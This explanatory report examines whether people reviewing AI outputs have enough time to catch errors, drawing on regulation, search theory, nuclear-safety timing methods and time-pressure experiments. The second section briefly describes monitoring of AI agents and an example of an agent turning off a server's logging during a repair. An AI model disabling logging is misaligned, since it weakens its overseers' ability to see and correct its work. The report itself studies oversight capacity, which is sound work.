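# Whether human reviewers of AI outputs have enough time to review competently

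## Who reviews AI outputs and what counts as enough time

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Software companies, hospitals, AI laboratories and public offices all use human reviewers, and the law expects them to for some decisions. The check is worth little if the reviewer has forty seconds for something that takes ten minutes to read properly. Finding out whether reviewers have enough time requires defining "review time", because the term can refer to several different quantities.

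### Four kinds of review

Software engineers usually review code one pull request at a time. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a colleague must approve before it joins the main program. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that does multi-step programming work by itself, submits a change to how an online shop calculates refunds. The engineer who approves it has to read the changed lines, know which other parts of the program depend on them, and notice what the agent left out, such as a test for a refund larger than the purchase.

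AI laboratories also review the actions their agents take while working. Monitoring software scans logs of these actions and flags suspicious ones for a staff member to examine. For example, it might flag an agent that turned off a server's logging while repairing a failed experiment. The reviewer then has to work out why the agent did this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that apparent sabotage can come from an ambiguous instruction or incompetence. The evidence the reviewer needs may be hundreds of steps earlier in the log.

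Clinicians often end their review of an AI output by signing it. For example, an AI system drafts a note of a consultation, and the doctor signs it into the patient's record. If the draft wrongly records a penicillin allergy as "no known allergies", it still reads well, so the doctor will catch the error only by comparing the note with what the patient said.

Another reviewer is the official who confirms a decision that software has already worked out, such as a household's monthly benefit. The amount may follow correctly from the data and still be wrong, for example because the household's rent went up and the form had no place to report it.

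These four reviewers have different things to check the output against, so no single number of minutes could suit them all. The engineer can run the code. The doctor has a memory of the conversation, which fades by the evening. The laboratory reader has a complete record, but it is often too long to read in full. The official has a file that may lack the key fact.

### Competent review and four measures of time

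A review is competent if it catches errors of a stated kind at a rate the organisation fixed in advance. A hospital might decide that doctors who sign AI drafts should catch 95 of every 100 wrong drug doses. The share of errors present that reviewers find is the catch rate, and errors that pass review are escaped errors, whether or not they come to light later. The organisation has to choose both the kind of error and the catch rate before anyone can say how much time is enough. An engineer may take five minutes to see whether a change will crash the program, but an hour to see whether it opens a security hole.

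Suppose a coding agent submits a change on Monday morning, and an engineer approves it on Thursday morning after reading it for two minutes. The engineer has an hour a day for reviews and twelve changes of similar size to review in those three days, which leaves fifteen minutes for each. A competent review of this change for security holes would take twenty-five minutes.

| Measure | Meaning | In this case |
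|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Clock time from the request to the decision, including waiting | 3 days |
| Time available | Working time the reviewer can give the item, after other duties and deadlines | 15 minutes |
| Time required | Working time a qualified reviewer needs to review the item competently | 25 minutes |
| Time used | Working time the reviewer in fact spends on the item | 2 minutes |

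Reviewers have enough time when the time available is at least the time required. Here the engineer has ten minutes too few, which is for whoever sets the workload to address. But the engineer also used only two of the fifteen minutes available, and a lighter workload might not change that. Perhaps the engineer trusts the agent, finds the work dull, or believes two minutes is enough. A manager can't identify either problem from the three days, because they consist almost entirely of waiting. A team that cuts them to one day will ship faster but may not review any more carefully.

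In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had a printed sample solution and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were about designing better interfaces, so they do not settle whether 20 minutes was enough. They do suggest that the time required depends on the method of review as well as the number of answers, though checking only borderline cases is adequate only if some missed errors in the rest are acceptable.

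### Shortages that more minutes do not cure

Reviewers also fail for reasons that have little to do with time. Faas and colleagues use a list of conditions from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if that person has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise and reduce the risks, is in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and wants to do the job properly. Time affects these conditions, although it isn't one of them. Learning about a particular case takes minutes of reading, and someone at the end of an overloaded shift has less control over their attention.

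However, each condition can fail even when the reviewer has plenty of time. A web developer who never studied cryptography can spend an afternoon reviewing an AI-written encryption routine and miss the flaw for lack of expertise. This is why the definition of time required refers to a *qualified* reviewer; if a novice needs three hours, the remedy is training or a different reviewer. An official whose superiors reverse every departure from the software's result lacks authority, and more time with the file won't change that.

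Lack of information is easy to mistake for lack of time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes a civil servant who might once have assessed a family's finances by talking with them at home. Now both sides have to rely on an online form, and some situations are too complex for a form. Reading the form for twenty minutes instead of five will not supply the missing facts. The official could phone the family in that time, but only if allowed to call and to act on the answer, which is roughly the flexibility the authority recommends.

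A recruitment case in *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, points the other way. A hiring manager sees each candidate's full answers and a red, amber or green score, and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager has the information, training and power to decide, but lacks either time or the will to use it. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on scores when there were many applications. This hints that time is the problem, though a manager with enough time might also skim the red candidates.

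One way to test whether reviewers are short of time is to give them more of it on comparable items and see whether they catch a larger share of the errors. If they don't, they lack something else.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define terms for the same problem at the scale of a whole organisation. They write about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems increasingly write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results used to create new AI systems. They define a company's oversight of that process as the extent to which it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI outputs for errors. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the demand and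 the oversight the company actually achieves.

That subtraction does not include capacity. A company can leave capacity unused to save money or out of negligence, much as the engineer left thirteen minutes unused. Review time fits this scheme fairly well. The total time required to check every output that needs it is part of demand, the time available is part of capacity, and the time used is part of what the company achieves.

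Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than human ones, and all of these may need review. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of a codebase they need to spot errors. Losing it would presumably also slow each review. But AI systems leave fuller records of their work than people do, AI tools can take over some of the checking, and better systems may make fewer mistakes. Automating routine work also frees hours for review, although Chan and colleagues concede in a footnote that researchers could spend those hours making AI more capable instead. They do not reach a conclusion on the net effect, but they propose fourteen metrics for tracking it, three of which directly concern review time.

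The simplest metric is time allocation. Software would sort researchers' screen activity into categories, including the review of AI-generated outputs, and the company would report the share of working time spent on each. This measures the total time used, which could be divided by the number of outputs reviewed to give an average per output. Chan and colleagues count time allocation among the easier oversight metrics for a company to start with, but warn that hours are an imperfect guide to quality and that screen records miss mental effort.

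Their defect metric comes closer to measuring competence. A company would randomly sample pull requests, data analyses and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. It would then compare defect rates across levels of review. This is the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, and the results would need careful interpretation because companies may count anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit as human review. Riskier outputs also probably get closer attention, so a raw comparison could make thorough review look useless.

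The third is a regular staff survey. The sample questions cover how much faster staff work with AI tools, how many hours a week the tools save, whether the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher, how daily tasks have shifted, and how much AI progress will speed up over the next six months. "Review of AI-generated outputs" is one of the suggested task categories. A company that used these questions unchanged could learn that its reviewers work 30 per cent faster with AI help, but not whether they have enough time to review properly. Sufficiency surveys in other professions include a direct question about this.

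### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the providers who develop them and the deployers who use them. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though exceptions may apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

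The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could well include working hours, but the article does not say so, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It sets no minimum time for a review.

Neither article applies yet. Under a 2026 amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission's guidelines are due to cover both articles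 and could be more specific about time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Workload is an example of such context, since providers do not control how many cases an official gets in a day.

Both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart restrict significant decisions that software makes about people on its own. Adding a human step takes a decision outside those rules only if the person's involvement is meaningful, so a review can be too perfunctory to count. In the recruitment case, the ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a manager made each one. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM), gives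 its latest general criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to change the outcome, have the ability to influence it and the authority to alter it, understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. The criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. They set no minimum review time, but an employer that applies them all to every candidate will need a lot of time.

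The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May 2026, and a statutory code will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance treats time as one influence among several. According to Privacy-Web's summary, *Betere besluitvorming met AI*, time constraints or an unclear system can affect an employee's decision. The summary gives no minimum review time.

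Much review falls outside these rules. The engineer with the refund code and the laboratory reader with the flagged log usually aren't overseeing a high-risk system or making a decision about a person. For reviewers the rules do cover, the most direct official statement about time is on the *Human review* page of the ICO's audit toolkit. It tells organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend "appropriate time" on their tasks, but each organisation must work out how many minutes that is.

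## Calculating how long one review takes

A thorough review of a written output takes at least as long as reading it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. A 2,000-word report therefore takes an average reader a little over eight minutes, and someone reading 300 words a minute nearly seven. People reading English as a second language need longer.

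Suppose the log shows that someone approved that report after two minutes. To read it all, they would have needed to read 1,000 words a minute. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest reading with comprehension confirmed in a laboratory is no more than 800 words a minute, and in that test the words were flashed one after another in the same spot so that readers didn't have to move their eyes. So the reviewer did not read the whole report with understanding, unless they read it earlier or on paper and the log missed it.

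An approval after five minutes is harder to interpret. Reading the whole report in that time would take a speed of 400 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read but slower than the rates the psychologist Ronald Carver gave for skimming for ideas (about 450) and scanning for a particular word (650). The reviewer probably skimmed. That may be enough to check whether the report has a section on costs, but not to catch a wrong figure that could be anywhere in it.

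A long review time is much weaker evidence about the quality of a review than a short one. Twenty recorded minutes could include a phone call. The reviewer could also have read every word without comparing any numbers with their sources, and for many outputs that comparison is most of the reviewer's work. Words per minute is also a poor measure for code or an agent's log.

Some old reading tests better show how fast people read when looking for mistakes. Brysbaert describes several in which students had to mark a word that did not fit in each short paragraph. With texts at primary-school level, they read about 309 words a minute. In a similar test with college-level texts, they read 212, and another test gave 154 words a minute for students in 1928 and 130 for students in 1978. Miles Tinker, who used the easy test, objected that the harder ones made people trade speed against accuracy. That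 trade-off is a flaw in a measure of reading speed, but reviewers face it too. At 130 to 154 words a minute, the 2,000-word report takes 13 to 15 minutes. The tests also differed in length and difficulty, so the search for odd words can't explain the whole slowdown. Unlike reviewers, though, the students knew that every paragraph had something wrong with it.

### From minutes to a catch rate

Estimating a catch rate from review time requires some idea of how people find things. Bernard Koopman developed a theory of this for the US Navy in the 1940s, for lookouts and other searchers. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treats the glimpses of someone searching by eye as essentially independent trials, so earlier failures don't change a glimpse's chance of success.

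The same reasoning gives a formula for review. Suppose an output contains an error, and a reviewer who keeps looking finds it after k minutes on average. Divide a review of V minutes into n short looks. Each look lasts V/n minutes and has a chance of about V/(nk) of finding the error, so the chance that every look misses it is (1 − V/(nk)) multiplied by itself n times. As the looks get shorter and more numerous, that product approaches exp(−V/k). The rest is the chance of success:

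chance of finding the error in V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/k)

If k is 5 minutes, the results are as follows.

| Minutes of checking | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 11.5 | 90% |
| 15 | 95% |
| 23 | 99% |

The returns diminish quickly. A reviewer finds 63 per cent of errors in the first five minutes, but only 4 per cent in the last eight minutes in the table. Each time the reviewer halves the share of errors missed, it takes another three and a half minutes. By the same formula, a catch rate of C requires k × ln(1/(1 − C)) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. The reviewer also needs time to open the file and understand the task.

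The engineer who reviewed a change for security holes needed 25 minutes, had 15 and used 2. If "competent" there meant catching 95 per cent of such holes, k must be about 8.3 minutes. The engineer would then have caught 83 per cent of them in 15 minutes, and 21 per cent in the 2 minutes actually spent.

An organisation can estimate k by planting errors, then dividing the total time reviewers spend searching, including unsuccessful searches, by the number of errors they find. Averaging only the successful searches would underestimate k if reviewers have a time limit. The average time to detect a target is shorter in searches with a time limit than in searches without one (*Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search*, 2005), partly because the limit cuts off the slow finds. If the true k is 5 minutes and the limit is also 5 minutes, the errors that reviewers find take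 them 2.1 minutes on average. A manager who used that figure would set review times at less than half of what they should be.

#### Where the formula misleads

Some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half are typing mistakes with a k of 2 minutes, and half are faults of reasoning with a k of 20 minutes. In a five-minute trial, reviewers would catch 57 per cent overall. Fitting the formula to that result gives a k of about 6 minutes and a forecast that reviewers will catch 95 per cent in 18 minutes. They would actually catch 80 per cent in that time, and would need 46 minutes to catch 95 per cent. This is a good reason to estimate k separately for each kind of error, and to be suspicious of long review times extrapolated from short trials.

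The formula also assumes that each look is independent, and when that is wrong it can underestimate or overestimate what a reviewer will find. A reviewer who checks nine figures against nine source lines will have found every wrong one after the ninth, whereas the formula never reaches 100 per cent. Someone who is tired after forty minutes, or who doesn't know what a timing attack looks like, may gain almost nothing from another ten minutes. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but said it had definite drawbacks in others. The formula is a reasonable first guess for an error that could be anywhere, until a trial with planted errors gives a measured curve.

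### How much checking pays

With a k of 5, a 95 per cent catch rate takes fifteen minutes per draft, whether the AI system gets one draft in five wrong or one in five thousand. With the second system, reviewers would spend nearly all of that time on drafts with nothing wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a reviewer should check each draft to minimise the total time spent, including the time someone later spends on errors the reviewer missed.

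Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error. Repairing an error during the review takes R minutes, and dealing with it after it has escaped takes c minutes. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still has an unfound error is q × exp(−V/k). The next minute has a chance of roughly 1/k of finding it if it is there, and finding it saves c − R minutes. So another minute is worth spending as long as

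q × exp(−V/k) × (c − R)/k is greater than 1.

At the start V is zero, and the condition becomes q > k/(c − R). If the AI system's error rate is below that threshold, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error means a loss of 600 minutes (ten hours). The break-even error rate is then 5/590, about 0.85 per cent. Above that rate, the best checking time is k × ln(q/break-even rate).

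The table applies this to four AI systems. Its last two columns are for a reviewer who believes the system makes a tenth as many errors as it does.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors escaping, per 100 drafts | Checking time if over-trusting | Errors escaping if over-trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85 | 4.3 min | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85 | 0.8 min | 8.5 |
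| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85 | 0 min | 2 |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5 | 0 min | 0.5 |

The checking time a reviewer needs falls with the logarithm of the AI system's error rate. With a k of 5, every additional 11.5 minutes of checking cuts the share of errors missed to a tenth. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, the reviewer can therefore spend 11.5 minutes less on checking and let through as many errors as before. Going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy saves as much time as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, as long as the stakes are high enough that checking is still worthwhile at 99.9 per cent.

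Review time per draft falls slowly compared with how fast output can grow. If a team replaces a system that gets 20 per cent of drafts wrong with one that gets 2 per cent wrong, and the new system produces ten drafts for every one before, the ten take 43 minutes to check where the one took 16. The share of errors getting through stays at 0.85 per cent until the AI system passes the break-even rate, because the reviewer offsets every gain in reliability by checking less.

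The falling catch rate in the table conflicts with defining a competent review by a fixed catch rate. An organisation can reasonably fix either the catch rate or the share of errors left after review, but it has to choose. If it promises to catch 95 per cent of wrong drug doses, a better AI system won't shorten any single review. If it promises that no more than one signed note in a hundred will contain a wrong dose, review times can come down as the system improves, but only while someone keeps measuring the error rate.

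Lijo calculates that reviewers would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind without finding a single error to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below the 0.85 per cent threshold. They can stop checking only after that.

The result also depends on who loses time to an escaped error. The model assumes the reviewer counts all ten hours, even when somebody else loses them. If the reviewer personally loses only one hour, the break-even rate rises from 0.85 to 10 per cent. That reviewer then has no reason of their own to check a system that gets one draft in twelve wrong, and having more time for review would not change that.

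#### Why over-trust looks fast

Suppose a reviewer thinks the system with a 20 per cent error rate has a rate of 2 per cent. They check each draft for 4.3 minutes, which would be the right time if they were correct about the rate. Anyone timing the work would see 11.5 minutes saved per draft. But ten times as many errors get through, and the extra errors add an average of 45 minutes of later work per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

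Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes that the system makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking. When nobody is sure of the error rate, it makes sense to assume a high one.

These numbers assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, that the exponential formula describes how reviewers find it, and that repairs always work. They also assume that the reviewer chooses the checking time that minimises expected cost, given what they believe about the error rate, and checks for all of that time even after finding an error. Lijo finds that if the chance of finding an error rises or falls during the check, the logarithmic rule fails and the share of errors that escape is no longer constant. If reviewers stop at the first error, the share is only roughly constant, at 0.84 per cent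 for an error rate of 2 per cent and 0.60 per cent for an error rate of 30 per cent. The conclusion about over-trust doesn't depend on the exponential formula. Lijo proves that, for any curve relating checking time to detection, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate will never check longer or let fewer errors through than one who estimates it correctly.

That proof is about a reviewer who weighs tradeoffs sensibly, which people may not do. Lijo's experiment doesn't show whether they do, because its reviewers were AI systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, checked short financial briefs against company filings. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. Nine lookups were enough to check everything, and the prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours.

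With one, three and nine lookups allowed, the AI reviewer caught 32, 48 and 100 per cent of the planted errors, so the first lookups were worth the most. However, when it could choose how many lookups to make and the prompt gave the true error rate, 96 per cent of its reviews used either none or all nine, so the smooth logarithmic rule appeared only in the average. The result on over-trust was clearer. In 40 briefs where the true error rate was 30 per cent but the prompt gave it as 3 per cent, the AI reviewer made about seven fewer lookups, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. None got through when the prompt was accurate.

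This evidence comes from one model that had its costs written out for it, a situation quite different from that of a doctor at the end of a clinic. The closest human evidence Lijo cites is an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 on a task it handled badly were faster than a control group and more often wrong. Lijo acknowledges that consultants who felt little was at stake would have behaved the same way.

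### Deadlines and safety margins

Lijo's reviewer can continue for as long as checking is worthwhile, but many reviewers face a deadline, such as a scheduled release or an agent's action that will take effect unless somebody stops it. Nuclear engineers have a well-developed method for this situation. After a fire in a power plant, operators may have to leave the control room and close a valve by hand before the reactor's cooling fails, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide whether a plant may rely on them to do this in time. The NRC's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), sets out how its staff can judge this.

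The plant first determines the time available, meaning the clock time from the first cue to when harm occurs if nobody acts. It then has a crew carry out the action as realistically as possible, including the diagnosis, the walk to the valve and the use of any breathing apparatus. If the crew finishes within the time available, the action is *feasible*. It is *reliable* only if different crews could repeat it dependably under varying conditions, so an action that works in one attempt out of three is feasible but not reliable.

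The plant needs spare time for what the demonstration left out. Doors may be locked, radios may fail, smoke may slow people down, and some crews are slower than others. In 2004 the NRC asked six experts to estimate how much time such problems would add. For a set of actions that took 24 minutes in the demonstration, their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They also wanted some time for operators to notice and correct their own mistakes, and they agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC published the factor of two to illustrate the experts' reasoning and warned analysts not to treat it as a rule.

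Suppose a coding agent schedules a change to a payments database at 2.00, and the change will run at 3.00 unless an engineer cancels it. The engineer sees the alert at 2.15 and needs five minutes to cancel, which leaves 40 minutes for the review. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides the timeline for reactor operators in the same way, giving separate figures for the delay before the cue, the time to work out a response and the time to carry it out. If reviewers in a trial took 25 minutes, the review is feasible. But doubling that gives 50 minutes, which is more than the 40 available, so the company hasn't shown that the review is reliable.

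The company could then schedule such changes for later or have someone watch for alerts to avoid losing the first fifteen minutes. It could also make the change wait for an engineer's approval, so that a slow review only delays the work. Similarly, if operators at a nuclear plant can't act reliably in time, the NRC's guide suggests protection that doesn't depend on them, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

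The trial has to be fair. The guide tells plants not to pick their most recently trained crew and let it prepare, and notes that operators can be optimistic about how long actions take. A software company makes the same mistake if it times its best engineer on a change they already know. Review is also harder to time than closing a valve, because no indicator shows when a reviewer has found everything. The measured time is therefore meaningful only if the trial included planted errors and the reviewers caught enough of them. Since the factor of two came from six people considering plant conditions such as smoke and stiff handwheels, a company should base its own margin on how much its reviewers' times vary.

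Later methods account for that variation by estimating the full range of times required and times available, then calculating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. This probability is part of a method that Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra developed for the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). Analysts typically reduce the time required to a single number instead, such as the average or the 95th percentile, and *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that this can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions.

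The share of reviews that run out of time depends on how much the times vary, as well as on their averages. In the database example, suppose review times follow a normal curve with an average of 25 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. About 7 per cent of reviews will then need more than the forty minutes available. If the time available averages forty minutes but also has a standard deviation of 10, because engineers see some alerts sooner than others, the share that run out of time doubles to 14 per cent. With a fixed fifty minutes, it would be under 1 per cent.

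People can fail even when they have enough time, as when an operator with an hour to spare misreads a gauge. IDHEAS-ECA combines the probability of running out of time with the probability of failing for other reasons. An NRC paper on the method lists training, fatigue, interruptions and unreliable information among the influences on the second probability. For reviewers, missing expertise or a missing document would raise this second probability.

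### Measured review times for AI work

All these calculations need a measured review time, and few exist for AI outputs. One early figure comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals in 44 occupations compared AI-produced work with work by human experts, without being told which was which. The tasks came from the professionals' own fields and produced things like spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. On 220 of these tasks, software recorded how long each grader took to grade a task for the first time, and the average was 109 minutes.

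Experts reported that doing the task from scratch took them an average of 404 minutes, and other experts checked these reports. Review, at 109 minutes, therefore took about 27 per cent as long as the work itself. This share is less certain than it seems, because a summary table elsewhere in the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would make it 19 per cent. Review is substantial work on either figure. An average reader could read almost 26,000 words in 109 minutes, so these experts were presumably doing much more than reading the finished product.

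Patwardhan and colleagues used the figure to estimate how much time AI saves. In their simplest realistic case, an expert gets a draft from the AI, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than the experts worked, but its drafts beat the human version only 39 per cent of the time. Once they added 109 minutes to review every draft and 404 minutes to redo each failed one by hand, the process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, it was slower.

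The assumption that every failed draft has to be redone from scratch is pessimistic, since many would need only small repairs. Lijo therefore calculates the most time this process could save. Even if every GPT-5 draft were perfect, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, so the process could be no more than about 3.6 times faster. A better model can't raise that limit by much, but reviewing faster or reviewing only some of the drafts could.

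The 109-minute average is the time graders spent, which may differ from the time a competent review requires. It may be too high, because the graders were ranking two or more pieces of work and writing detailed justifications, which takes longer than approving one piece. They were also new to each task, while a manager who set the work would already know the background. The figure could equally be too low, because nobody planted errors or measured how many the graders missed, and two graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time. The average also covers tasks that take from half an hour to a hundred hours to do, so it can't serve as a standard for any one of them.

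Later work on the same 220 tasks has not produced a better figure for review time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses recorded times for experts who completed the tasks with AI help, but each time is a single total for setting up, prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting for the AI system to finish.

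## Experiments that cut review time or plant errors

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey published an experiment in 2015 that tested whether radiologists miss more when they read scans faster. Five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a set of 53, which the team had sorted into four levels of difficulty. The team first measured how long each radiologist normally took to report a scan. Each radiologist then reported 12 randomly assigned scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

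At normal speed, the radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports, or 10 per cent. At double speed, they made 16 in 60, or 27 per cent. Four of the five did worse at double speed. The same people worked at both speeds, so a difference in skill between fast and slow readers can't explain the gap.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 3% of the time. With so few reports, the true increase could be from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and even that range is too narrow because only five people wrote the reports, so they aren't independent. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with scans closer to a normal workload. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin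 found that many papers on this subject rely on small numbers of radiologists and scans. They accept this in a pilot study but object when people apply the results to all radiologists.

The experiment also didn't test the radiologists with more time than usual. At their own pace, they missed something major in one report in ten, and nobody knows whether they would have missed less with twice as long. So the study is good evidence that half the usual time is too little, but not that the usual time is enough.

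### AI advice under time pressure

Someone who reviews an AI output starts with an answer in front of them. People tend to stay too close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*, and moving away from it takes time and effort. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra time helps. They asked 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a class, showing them an AI system's prediction and ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and weekly study hours. After 15 practice questions, each participant answered 36 more in four randomly ordered blocks, which allowed 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per question.

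For eight of the questions, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants caught 48 per cent of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a false prediction meant getting the question right. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

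On the other 28 questions, participants rejected about 10 per cent of the AI predictions however long they had. The AI predictions were 58 per cent accurate across all 36 questions, which implies that seven of these 28 were the system's own mistakes. Even if participants had rejected only wrong predictions, they would have caught only about 40 per cent of those mistakes. The researchers had chosen the eight reversed predictions so that participants would know enough to disagree. Extra time helped participants catch those errors, but made no visible difference on the questions where they knew no more than the AI system.

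Rastogi and colleagues then gave 479 people a similar task with a limited total time. Some had about 18 seconds for every question. Others had 25 seconds when the AI system's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Both groups got about 61 per cent right overall. On low-confidence questions where the AI system was wrong, the extra seven seconds raised accuracy only from 36.4 to 37.5 per cent. Accuracy reached 43.8 per cent in another group that had the same uneven timings and could also see whether the system's confidence was low or high. People who had 25 seconds and no AI prediction got 61.8 per cent of these questions right, so hiding the AI answer would have helped far more than adding time.

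#### Why overall accuracy can hide the damage

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave participants logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw two countdown clocks, one for the session and one for a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. Some saw the AI recommendation straight away, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

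| Condition | Seconds per puzzle, without → with clocks | Score | Followed a wrong or inferior recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI shown first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| AI shown after own answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When the AI recommendation came first, the clocks nearly halved the time participants used and barely changed their overall score. But the share of faulty recommendations they accepted rose from 41 to 59 per cent. A manager who tracked only the overall score would miss that the clocks made participants worse at catching errors, which is the purpose of review.

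The effect varied between people. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who followed faulty advice often and those who did so less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the frequent followers scored 55 per cent when they saw the AI recommendation first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation first. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating before anyone uses it to assign reviewers to different procedures.

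Time pressure can also make people ignore AI advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered counting and spatial puzzles alone, then saw an AI suggestion and gave a final answer. Those with more time for the final answer followed the suggestion more often. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) suggests that anchoring could explain both this result and the one from Rastogi and colleagues, because people in a hurry stay with whichever answer came first. If that is right, a rushed reviewer who reads the AI output first will let its errors through, while one who forms a view first will miss some of its good corrections.

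#### Experiments since 2024

In most later experiments, haste also increased reliance on AI, but the results give more reason to doubt that extra time will undo this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with an AI system's help. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Participants with more professional experience relied on the AI less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same figures, apparently from the same experiment, and also reports that participants' confidence hardly changed. Relying on advice does harm only when the advice is wrong, so the rise in reliance doesn't by itself mean more mistakes.

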